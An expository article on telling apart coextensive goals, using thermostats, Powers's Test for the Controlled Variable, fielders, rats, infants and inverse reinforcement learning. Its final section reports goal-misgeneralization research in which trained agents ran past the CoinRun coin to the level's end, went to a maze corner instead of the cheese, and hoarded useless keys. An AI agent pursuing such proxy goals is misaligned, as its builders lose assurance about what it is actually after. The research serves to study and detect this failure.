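# Telling apart goals that fit the same behaviour: coextensive targets and perturbation tests

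## What does it mean for behaviour to fit several targets equally well?

A system's target is the variable or outcome it controls, pursues or optimizes. Engineers attribute targets to control devices, biologists to animals, economists to consumers and AI researchers to trained programs. An agent's target is usually called a "goal". Observers mostly have to infer a target from behaviour, and behaviour often fits more than one candidate.

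Targets are coextensive when they fit the behaviour equally well in every situation observed so far. The word comes from logic, where two terms are coextensive if they apply to exactly the same things. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning but apply to the same animals. To tell coextensive targets apart, an observer needs a distinguishing case, which is a situation where the targets call for different behaviour. The observer can wait for one to occur or try to produce one with a perturbation test, which is a deliberate change to the system's surroundings, inputs, beliefs or internals, made to see which target its behaviour follows. Such a change is an intervention when the experimenter sets a variable from outside or alters what produces it.

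### A thermostat and a video game

A living-room thermostat is set to 20 °C and switches the furnace on whenever its sensor reads below that. Over a month of cold nights and crowded evenings, an observer sees both the room's temperature and the sensor's reading stay near 20 °C. These observations fit "it keeps the room at 20 °C" and "it keeps its own reading at 20 °C" equally well.

The other example, from machine learning, is the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to raise a numerical score. The agents scored 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was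 at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that reliably gets there may be pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

The coin was the intended goal, and the end of the level was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that gave nearly the same behaviour in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but uses that competence to pursue something other than the intended goal. The CoinRun agents became the standard illustration of this failure once the experimenters moved the coin. There were also more than two candidate goals, since Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent heading for any tall, left-facing wall would have looked the same in training.

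### Why correlated causes make rival targets

The thermostat also has more than two candidate targets. From the outside in, they are the occupant's comfort, the temperature of the room, the temperature of the air touching the sensor, the reading, and the error signal inside the device. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a textbook that applies engineering control theory to organisms, supplies the general terms. The controlled variable is whatever the system keeps in a goal state, and a disturbance is anything that would push it out of that state. Inside the system, a perceptual signal is an analog of the controlled variable. The system compares this signal with a reference signal (here the dial setting), and the difference is the error signal, which drives the output.

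Each of these links largely determines the next. Room air circulates past the sensor, so the air at the sensor has nearly the same temperature as the room, and a working sensor turns that temperature into a matching number. Heat from the furnace therefore changes all the links together, and a hypothesis about one link predicts the same switching on and off as a hypothesis about its neighbour. This correlation depends on the house as well as the thermostat, so a change in the house can end it. For example, sunlight on the casing warms the air at the sensor without warming the room. The US Department of Energy advises householders to mount thermostats on an interior wall, away from sunlight, drafts, doorways and windows, to prevent such "ghost readings".

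Every neighbouring pair has a distinguishing case of this sort. A faulty sensor separates the reading from the air around it. Turning the dial separates the reading from the error signal, since a steady reading of 20 and an error of zero are no longer the same thing once the dial points to 22. Comfort parts from room temperature on a humid day, or when the occupant has a fever. (Comfort is really a side branch of the chain: room temperature affects it, but it has no effect on the sensor.)

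Candidate targets along such a chain differ in how far from the system one must look to check whether it has hit them. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Locality of goals*, calls this property locality. The goal "my sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be, and keeping the room at 23 °C is less local. Shimi draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to different inputs and outputs. Dennett thought that the number of equally satisfactory interpretations shrinks as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, so a thermostat is an extreme case.

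The same problem arises in perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls it the problem of distal content. If evolution favoured a visual system because it responded to some distant object, it also favoured responses to every nearer link in the causal chain, such as the light travelling from the object to the eye. A related puzzle concerns the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In its habitat, such things are food often enough for snapping at them to be useful, and philosophers disagree over whether the frog's visual state represents the food or only the small dark moving thing.

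### Targets as sets of states

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system in a way that suits thermostats and assumes no mind. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set (the target configuration set), and continues to do so when something perturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. A building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back. Billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one changes where they all come to rest.

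This definition already includes perturbation, but that does not make the target unique. Let V be the set of all configurations the system has visited, including those it passed through after every perturbation tried so far. Two target sets A and B fit equally well if they agree on V, so that A ∩ V = B ∩ V. For the thermostat, A might contain every configuration with the room at 20 °C, and B every configuration with the reading at 20. The two sets differ over configurations with sun on the sensor, so if V contains none of those, both sets fit the observed behaviour equally well.

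An example from Flint's essay shows how the same behaviour can fit two targets. A short program finds the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which has minima at 1.414… and −1.414…. Flint says the program will still arrive at 1.414… if one overwrites the guess while it runs, and gives the basin of attraction as every number the variable can hold. But if one overwrites the guess with −1, the program as printed settles at −1.414…. "The positive root of two" and "either root of two" are coextensive targets on every run in which the guess stays positive, and overwriting the guess once with a negative number is enough to tell them apart.

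Flint adds that robustness always holds along some dimensions and fails along others. A self-driving car may recover from being shifted on the road but not from a change to critical memory registers. So what we can say about a system's target depends on which perturbations we have tried.

### Targets as reward functions

For agents that make sequences of choices, the standard tools are the policy and the reward function. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes, which may serve to train an agent or merely to describe what it appears to pursue. In training, the person or program whose judgement sets the score is the evaluator, or grader. The expected return of policy π in situation θ under reward function R is

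V(π; θ, R) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. Write OPT(θ, R) for the set of policies with the highest expected return in θ. Then R and R′ are coextensive on a set S of situations if

OPT(θ, R) = OPT(θ, R′) for every θ in S.

A distinguishing case is a situation where the two sets differ. Four invented CoinRun levels illustrate this definition. Suppose one reward function gives 10 for touching the coin and the other gives 10 for touching the right-hand wall.

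| Level | Position of the coin | Best course if the coin pays | Best course if the wall pays | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flat ground | At the wall | Run right to the end | Run right to the end | Yes |
| 2. A pit | At the wall | Jump the pit, run to the end | Jump the pit, run to the end | Yes |
| 3. Two enemies | At the wall | Dodge both, run to the end | Dodge both, run to the end | Yes |
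| 4. A ledge halfway | On the ledge | Climb up and take the coin | Run on beneath the ledge | No |

On levels 1 to 3 the two rewards are coextensive, so a thousand more runs there would not show which one the agent is pursuing. Adding variety with pits and enemies does not help either, because it makes the agent more skilful without separating the two rewards. Level 4 separates the coin from the wall, but not the wall from "keep moving right".

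Moving the coin does not always show which goal an agent has. If the coin sat in a tunnel with no way round it, an agent heading for the wall would touch it by accident. Touching the coin ends the round in CoinRun, so the agent would look as if it had been seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

Coextensive targets become a problem under distribution shift, a change in which situations occur, or how often, between training or observation and later use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of distribution shift for this problem. The share of levels that are distinguishing rises from α in training to β in later use, and the worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. The paper's running example is a mouse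 in a maze whose cheese usually lies in one corner. As in this example, targets in practice are often only approximately coextensive. If one training level in a hundred resembled level 4, an agent that always ran to the wall would miss at most one coin in a hundred, and its score would hardly fall.

The information an observer loses to coextension can be measured in bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) groups goals into behaviour classes, putting two goals in the same class if they lead to the same policy over every history the agent can reach. A run of behaviour gives no more information about the goal than about its class. If a hundred equally likely goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent yields at most one bit, but identifying its goal takes about 6.6 bits. The paper distinguishes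 this from another obstacle, that two different policies can also produce indistinguishable runs.

### Ambiguity that no test can remove

Some rival reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every case. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate these from rivals that can be told apart. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available data under stated assumptions, sometimes ignoring harmless changes such as rescaling.

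Amin and Singh call the harmless changes representational unidentifiability. Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and adding a constant c changes each policy's expected return from V to aV + c/(1 − γ). Since a and c are the same for every policy, the ranking doesn't change. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states therefore produce the same behaviour as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment that anyone could build from those states, where an environment is one setting with its own dynamics and distribution of situations. Amin and Singh call such reward functions behaviourally equivalent, which amounts to being coextensive on all possible environments. The result requires the agent to receive the constant at every step forever. A per-step bonus that stopped when the round ended would give a CoinRun agent a reason to delay finishing.

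Amin and Singh also group constant reward functions with changes of units, though these fit less comfortably there. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, including the one the agent follows, so no series of experiments can exclude it. But indifference is hardly a change of units, since an indifferent agent, unlike a coin-seeker, might do anything in the next environment. Amin and Singh handle this by stipulating that a method succeeds if it recovers every non-constant reward up to a change of units, and that any answer is acceptable when the true reward is constant.

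Everything else is experimental unidentifiability, where the rewards differ in situations the observer has not yet seen. Their example is a grid maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The observed routes fit a reward at x alone, but they also fit a smaller additional reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Rearranging the walls shows that y does attract the agent, and a further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

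The maze also shows that behaviour can fit two targets that are not strictly coextensive. If only x is rewarded, any shortest path is optimal. If y also earns a small reward and some shortest paths pass through it, only those paths are optimal. The second set of optimal policies lies inside the first, so an agent that takes a shortest path through y fits both targets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their definition on this one-sided relation. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, because training on such a level can never penalize optimal pursuit of the proxy. An observer can be certain that a situation will tell two targets apart only if no policy is optimal for both.

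Even then, the inference assumes that the agent acts optimally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider this unlikely for agents built on language models, and one of their experiments shows why. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way. In grids with a key but no door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This could be because the model placed a small value on keys or because it wrongly expected to need the key. Deciding between these explanations requires a model of the agent's errors as well as a list of candidate targets.

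## How does disturbing a system show which variable it controls?

A system that controls a variable resists disturbances to it. In *The Nature of Robots*, William Powers (1979) turned this fact into a procedure for finding targets, the Test for the Controlled Variable. Powers founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they sense at values they set for themselves. On this theory, a driver on a windy road controls the view of the lane ahead, adjusting the steering with each gust to keep that view where they want it.

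Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, demonstrates the idea with only two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter pulls on one band while a second person pulls on the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the experimenter pulls back, the second person pulls back equally far. An observer who didn't know the task might think the second person was copying the experimenter's hand. With identical bands, "mirror the other hand" and "keep the knot on the dot" are coextensive targets. Replacing one band with a stiffer one would distinguish them, because the second person would then have to move a different distance from the experimenter to keep the knot still.

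### The steps of the test

Powers lists nine steps, which reduce to five:

1. Define a variable that the system might be controlling. It must be something that can vary. Nobody controls a car as such, but people do control its speed, its direction or how dirty it gets.
2. Predict how far a given disturbance would move the variable if nothing resisted.
3. Apply disturbances of several sizes and in several directions, and measure how far the variable really moves.
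4. Compare the two. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the system is not controlling it. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance and by what means.
5. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block that sense. If the resistance continues, the system was sensing something else.

Powers illustrates the last two steps with an imaginary statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it, because motors in the base lean it the other way. The experimenter first covers a nearby photocell, to test the obvious guess that a machine uses it to detect tilt and keep the statue upright. This only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists. The experimenter then disconnects four strain gauges in the base, which register where the statue's weight bears down, and a push now tilts the statue. The statue's visible angle and the position of its weight had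 moved together, so only the check on sensing showed which of them the machine was using.

Watching a system without disturbing it may not show which variable it controls. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, describes a computer demonstration in which three cars trail a red car around the screen. One is following the red car, and the other two happen to be travelling the same path. All three look alike until the viewer drags the red car off course with the mouse, and then only the car that was following it goes after it.

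### Scoring the comparison

A common way to score step 4 is to compare two variances. V_exp is how much the variable would be expected to vary if nothing opposed the disturbances, and V_obs is how much it did vary:

stability = 1 − V_obs / V_exp.

A score near 1 means something is holding the variable steady, and a score near 0 means the disturbances are having their full effect.

The mathematics of a feedback loop shows what score to expect. Marken describes the loop with two equations that hold at the same time. In simplified form, the output o is proportional to the gap between the reference r and the perception p, and the perception is the sum of what the output contributes and the disturbance d:

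o = G(r − p) and p = Fo + d.

Substituting the first equation into the second, and writing L for the product GF, gives

p = rL/(1 + L) + d/(1 + L).

A disturbance moves the perception by 1/(1 + L) of its own size, where L is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the system reacts to error. With a loop gain of 30, the perception moves by about 3% of the disturbance, and the stability score is 0.999. With a loop gain of 1, it moves by half the disturbance, and the score is 0.75.

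Powers used a simple computer display to try the test on people. Three cursors drifted left and right, each pushed by its own hidden disturbance, and one handle moved all three (the middle one in the opposite direction to the others). The subject had to pick any cursor and hold it still for about a minute. Although the subject could see and move all three cursors, only the chosen one stayed roughly in place. The fifth step of the test is to cover that cursor with a strip of cardboard, which should end control.

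The same experiment shows why ordinary correlations can mislead. The position of the handle typically correlated at about 0.1 with the cursor the subject was controlling, and at 0.995 with the disturbance, which the subject could not see. An analyst who chose the variable most correlated with the subject's movements would pick the disturbance and discard the cursor. Powers concluded that the life sciences as a whole had been using the wrong model of behaviour. The test does not depend on that claim, since it requires only a system that resists disturbances.

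### Which disturbance to use

Section 1's thermostat shows that a disturbance can be real, and the system's resistance to it perfect, without separating the candidates. Let T be the temperature of the room and S the sensor's reading, with

S = T + b,

where b is any error in the reading. The controller drives S to 20, and normally b = 0.

Suppose someone opens a window in winter. T and S fall together, and the furnace runs until both are back at 20. Both variables pass the test, because each would have fallen much further without the furnace. The observer now knows that the thermostat controls something, but not whether it is T or S.

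Suppose instead that someone warms the sensor so that b = 3. The reading S jumps to 23 and the furnace stays off. The room cools until T = 17, when S = T + 3 is back at 20. Only the reading has returned to 20, so of these two candidates it is the controlled variable.

| Disturbance | Outcome if the reading is the target | Outcome if the room is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | S = 20, T = 20 | S = 20, T = 20 |
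| Warm the sensor by 3 | S = 20, T = 17 | S = 23, T = 20 |

(The house must be losing heat for this to work. In July, a thermostat that can only switch a furnace has no means of bringing the room down to 17.)

Opening the window failed as a test because it changed T, and S followed. Warming the sensor worked because it broke the link between T and S. To tell two targets apart, a disturbance has to break whatever normally makes them move together. A larger disturbance doesn't help if it leaves that link intact, so opening ten windows in a gale would have taught the observer no more than opening one.

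Each further link in the chain needs its own break. In the examples from section 1, sunlight on the casing rules out the room but leaves the air at the sensor, the reading and the error signal as possible targets. A faulty sensor then rules out the air, and turning the dial rules out the reading. Each break shows which side of it the target is on, so any two neighbouring variables remain coextensive until a disturbance separates them.

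### What a fielder controls

The same difficulty arises when a baseball fielder runs to catch a fly ball. Researchers have proposed at least three targets for the fielder, one of which is the place where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes this account as one in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, simulates its flight, runs to the predicted spot and waits there.

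The second account, optical acceleration cancellation, dates from 1968 and involves no prediction. The fielder watches the angle γ between eye level and the ball. If a ball is going to come down exactly where the fielder stands, then, ignoring air resistance,

tan γ = gt / 2v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since launch and v is the horizontal speed of the ball. So tan γ rises at a constant rate. If its rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. A fielder who keeps running backward or forward so as to cancel any such change will arrive at the right place without ever having worked out where it is. On the third account, the linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball's image travels along a straight line. This ties the image's upward movement to its sideways movement.

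On ordinary fly balls, all three accounts predict similar running paths that end in a catch. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) therefore used virtual balls that could follow physically impossible paths. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased the balls around a room 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). On some trials, the computer altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight.

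The three accounts now predict different movements. A fielder heading for a spot predicted from the early flight should keep running towards it. One who keeps the image on a straight line should also change sideways movement, because the image's upward and sideways motion must stay in proportion. One who cancels acceleration should adjust only by running forward or backward. The players' movements matched the last pattern, and the researchers concluded that fielders track the ball continuously and do not need to compute a landing point.

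In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) proposed that fielders do predict the landing point but keep revising the prediction, combining what they see with assumptions about gravity and the size of the ball. They note that this model is nearly indistinguishable from acceleration cancellation, the winner in the 2009 experiment, under conditions like those used there, even though that experiment altered the balls' flights. To tell the two models apart, they varied gravity. Eleven people, after one exclusion, each ran for 900 virtual balls under normal gravity or gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The balls started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from the runner's starting position.

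When the simulated gravity was stronger, the runners veered further from the ball's path, as they would if they partly assumed Earth's gravity and so overestimated the time left. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 0.19 and the simulated gravity about 0.81. The acceleration model could not reproduce the pattern even after Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable parameters. Their own model did not fully fit the results either. It missed an effect of gravity on sideways speed, and the runners' guesses about when the ball would arrive fitted a weight nearer 0.5. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of each flight, which may explain why the runners relied more on Earth's gravity for those guesses.

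Together, the two experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a fielder predicts once where to go and then runs there. They show less clearly whether the fielder controls an optical variable or a constantly updated prediction. The first experiment had seemed to answer that question because it included too few candidate explanations.

### What a rat presses for, and what an infant sees in a reach

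A perturbation can also change how much an animal values an outcome. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or it may be pressing because training has linked the movement to the lever, so that pressing no longer depends on its outcome. Every press during training fits both explanations.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested why rats press a lever for food by making them dislike one of two kinds of pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing the lever and received the other regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then paired one kind with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats rejected it. For some rats this was the earned food, and for the others it was the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing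 produced nothing. If it had still produced food, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and its behaviour would not have shown why it had pressed before.

Rats that had gone off the earned food pressed less than rats that had gone off the free food. Both groups had been ill and had gone off a food they used to eat, so general sickness could not explain the difference. The rats had been pressing, at least in part, for the particular food they earned.

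The result of such a test can change with practice. In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After the food lost its value, the first group pressed less, but the overtrained group kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists describe this as a change from goal-directed action to habit. Two animals with the same training task and the same visible behaviour can therefore differ in target, and a result from early in training may not hold later. It is less clear whether people change in the same way. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to induce such habits in people, partly by overtraining them, and failed each time.

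Amanda Woodward (1998), in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*, asked a similar question about how infants interpret a reach. A person reaching for a teddy bear on the left of a stage might be after the bear or might simply be reaching to the left. Nine-month-olds watched an actor repeatedly grasp one of two toys until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some test events the actor reached along the old path and grasped the other toy, and in others the actor reached along a new path to the original toy.

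Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them, and these infants looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy. They responded less to the change in the arm's path, although it was the more obvious difference. Other nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker response to the actor's arm, and a further experiment found the effect for a human grasp at six months.

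Unlike the other experiments, swapping the toys here showed which target the infants had attributed to the actor, not which target she was pursuing, because she was following instructions. Looking times are also indirect evidence, since an infant might attend to whatever a hand touches without any idea of a goal. The comparison with the inanimate object makes it less likely that infants attend to anything that is touched, but hands could still direct their attention in a way that other objects don't.

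### Objections and replies

Several functions of the same physical quantities can all pass the test. Suppose a computer varies the height of a rectangle on a screen while a person adjusts its width to keep its "size" constant. The person might be controlling the area, which is width times height, or the perimeter, which is twice their sum. If the person holds the area at exactly 100 while the height is 8, 10 and 12, the perimeter is 41, 40 and 40.7. If the width had stayed at 10, the perimeter would have been 36, 40 and 44. The perimeter therefore has a stability score of 0.98, even though the person is controlling the area.

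Experimenters can compare how rival definitions score and look for disturbances that make the scores differ. If the height takes the values 5, 10 and 20 instead, area still scores 1 but perimeter drops to 0.86. When a person cannot counteract the disturbance that would separate two candidates, Marken recommends simulation. The experimenter builds one model to control each candidate, runs both under the same conditions as the person, and sees which better reproduces the person's movements.

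Neither method can rule out a candidate that nobody has thought of. Marken accepts that passing the test establishes a purpose only tentatively, and that failing it rules out control of one variable but doesn't show that the behaviour has no purpose. Fielders again illustrate the problem, since Marken has argued that they control the velocity of the ball's image, not its acceleration. In the simulation *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, the acceleration model misses many balls that the velocity model catches. That is a reason to take velocity seriously, but to show that people control it, researchers would need to record how people run for a ball when the two models predict different running paths.

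Control can also be weak, or spread over several levels. A system with a loop gain of 0.2 would score only 0.31, and in a short, noisy recording that might look like no control. Longer recordings help. Multiple levels are harder to deal with, because in perceptual control theory the higher levels work by changing the references of the lower ones. A householder who turns the dial down whenever the air feels stuffy makes the reading wander, although the thermostat is controlling it closely at every moment. Powers answers that a controlled variable need not stay constant. In his display, a subject could keep a cursor swinging slowly in a chosen pattern by constantly moving the handle to correct for the hidden disturbance. The experimenter then has to test whether the subject is controlling the pattern, because the cursor's position at any one moment would fail the test.

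There may also be another control system above the one whose variable passes the test. In Powers's example, when the imaginary statue finally tilts, an angry groundskeeper leaps out of the bushes, and Powers remarks that the experimenter may have found another control system. Similarly, fielders must decide whether to run for a ball at all. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether a ball is catchable. Even if that strategy correctly describes how fielders run, it leaves out how they decide whether to run.

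Finally, a large enough disturbance may change the system under test. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) fitted a model to the behaviour of a person who used a handle to keep a cursor on a regularly moving target. They then made the target move irregularly, and later added a random disturbance to the cursor as well. With the same parameters, the model accurately predicted the person's handle movements in both new conditions, which suggests that neither change had altered how the person controlled the cursor.

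A harsher change did alter it. In a note reprinted with that article, Powers recalls an experiment in which he and Marken secretly reversed the effect of the handle, so movements that had corrected an error now enlarged it. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both moved away from the target in much the same way, but only the person then regained control. Powers and Marken had to add a second level to the model that could detect the runaway and reverse the first level's action. The reversal had activated a part of the system that milder tests had left idle, so a conclusion based only on behaviour after the recovery would have described a different arrangement from the one at work before the reversal.

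Starting with small disturbances reduces this risk, as does checking that the original behaviour returns once the disturbance ends. If the change is permanent, as it was for the poisoned rats, the experimenter needs a control group that goes through the same disruption without the change being tested. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, this group was the rats that were made averse to the free food.

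## What did agents trained on ambiguous levels turn out to pursue?

The builders of a trained agent know what they rewarded, but they cannot infer from this alone what the agent pursues. If several targets were coextensive on the training levels, the builders can find out which one the agent acquired only by observing it in a case where those targets would lead to different behaviour.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A group that met through the AI Safety Camp programme saw that the reward was ambiguous because the coin was always at the far right. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described the group's first results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues used a new name for the failure, goal misgeneralization, which came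 from Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights) did the same. In a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

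When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past the coin far less often. Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 results, put the reduction at about two thirds. An agent that missed every misplaced coin would have lost only about 2% of its reward, so the incentive to change was small. Shimi also noticed that more agents died or got stuck as the share of random coins rose. He suggested that they might have learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything better.

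Whether the coin attracted the original agents at all is less clear. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that could not see it, which suggests a slight attraction. But in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

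In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made a third comparison, in which their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50% for a simple program that cycled randomly between three rightward moves. The trained agent was also better at staying alive, which may account for the whole difference. Making the coin invisible is a better control, because it compares the same agent with and without a visible coin.

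In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a CoinRun agent hardly registers the coin. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain what to do. It mostly did so at the far right wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. They then trained two programs to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal encoding of the screen. It called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges.

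Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's encoding does not capture the coin. The evidence is indirect, since many coins lay on ledges and the second program could do well without looking for them. An earlier study of a different CoinRun network found that it seemed to give the coin positive value. When jbkjr and Langosco put that network into their modified levels, it too ran past the coin, and the positive value generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, pointed out that the network had been trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test changed more than the coin's position.

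Armstrong and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity without giving the agent more reward. Their proprietary method let an agent explore 50 test levels and then form two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This rose to 71.70% when a person looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the right one. The person supplied only one bit of information, but the agent had to form both hypotheses first. The agent also practised on the test levels, which the original agents never did.

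### Moving right or reaching the wall

Moving the coin did not distinguish the goal "reach the end wall" from the goal "move as far right as possible". The two are coextensive on an ordinary level because the character can't move right past the wall.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This favours "move right" as the goal, but not conclusively, because every successful training round had ended at the wall. The agents had never had to stop there or turn back, so an agent could value the wall but lack the skill to stay near it.

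The network had learned something different from what its behaviour showed. It had two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor, but the actor does not use it during play. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going.

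The actor's proxy goal was "move right", and the critic's was the wall. Both outputs came from one network trained on one reward, and nothing on the training levels had revealed that their goals differed. Langosco and colleagues warn that such a mismatch could cause failures even if a critic had learned the true value of each situation.

### Corners, colours and keys

In the next experiments, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They trained further agents with the cheese in a region of varying size around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

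In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. Part of the difference may be that the shortcut is less useful in CoinRun. A mouse that goes to the corner first is already close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun character that reaches the wall has run past the coin.

In a second maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). In an earlier version, an agent trained to find a yellow gem also favoured a yellow star over a red gem. The agents seemed to generalize by colour rather than shape.

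Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to examine this result and found that neither "colour" nor "shape" described it well. One problem was that shrinking the image to the network's input size made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line.

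Their explanation was that the network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, a green line looks exactly like the training target in the green grid and is absent from the red grid, where only the gem appears. When agents were tested with red lines against green lines on black backgrounds, about half preferred each colour, and this preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

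The rest of the variation remains unexplained. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So the same training procedure can produce agents with different targets, and a result from testing one agent may not hold for another. As with the fielders in section 2, the original comparison of two candidates left out a third that explained more.

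The last of the new games was Keys and Chests, in which agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. Agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they got distracted by the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the round trying to reach them.

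Langosco and colleagues describe this as pursuing an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, as if it were an end. Shimi asked whether "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" would fit equally well. Another explanation is that an agent used to plentiful chests might collect spare keys because it mistakenly expected to use them, as the language model in section 1 did. The agent's attempts to reach the pictures are harder to explain this way, since it already had those keys.

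Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since reproduced the same failure in grid worlds, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for it in agents that train on a sequence of tasks.

### A formal test for goal-directed behaviour

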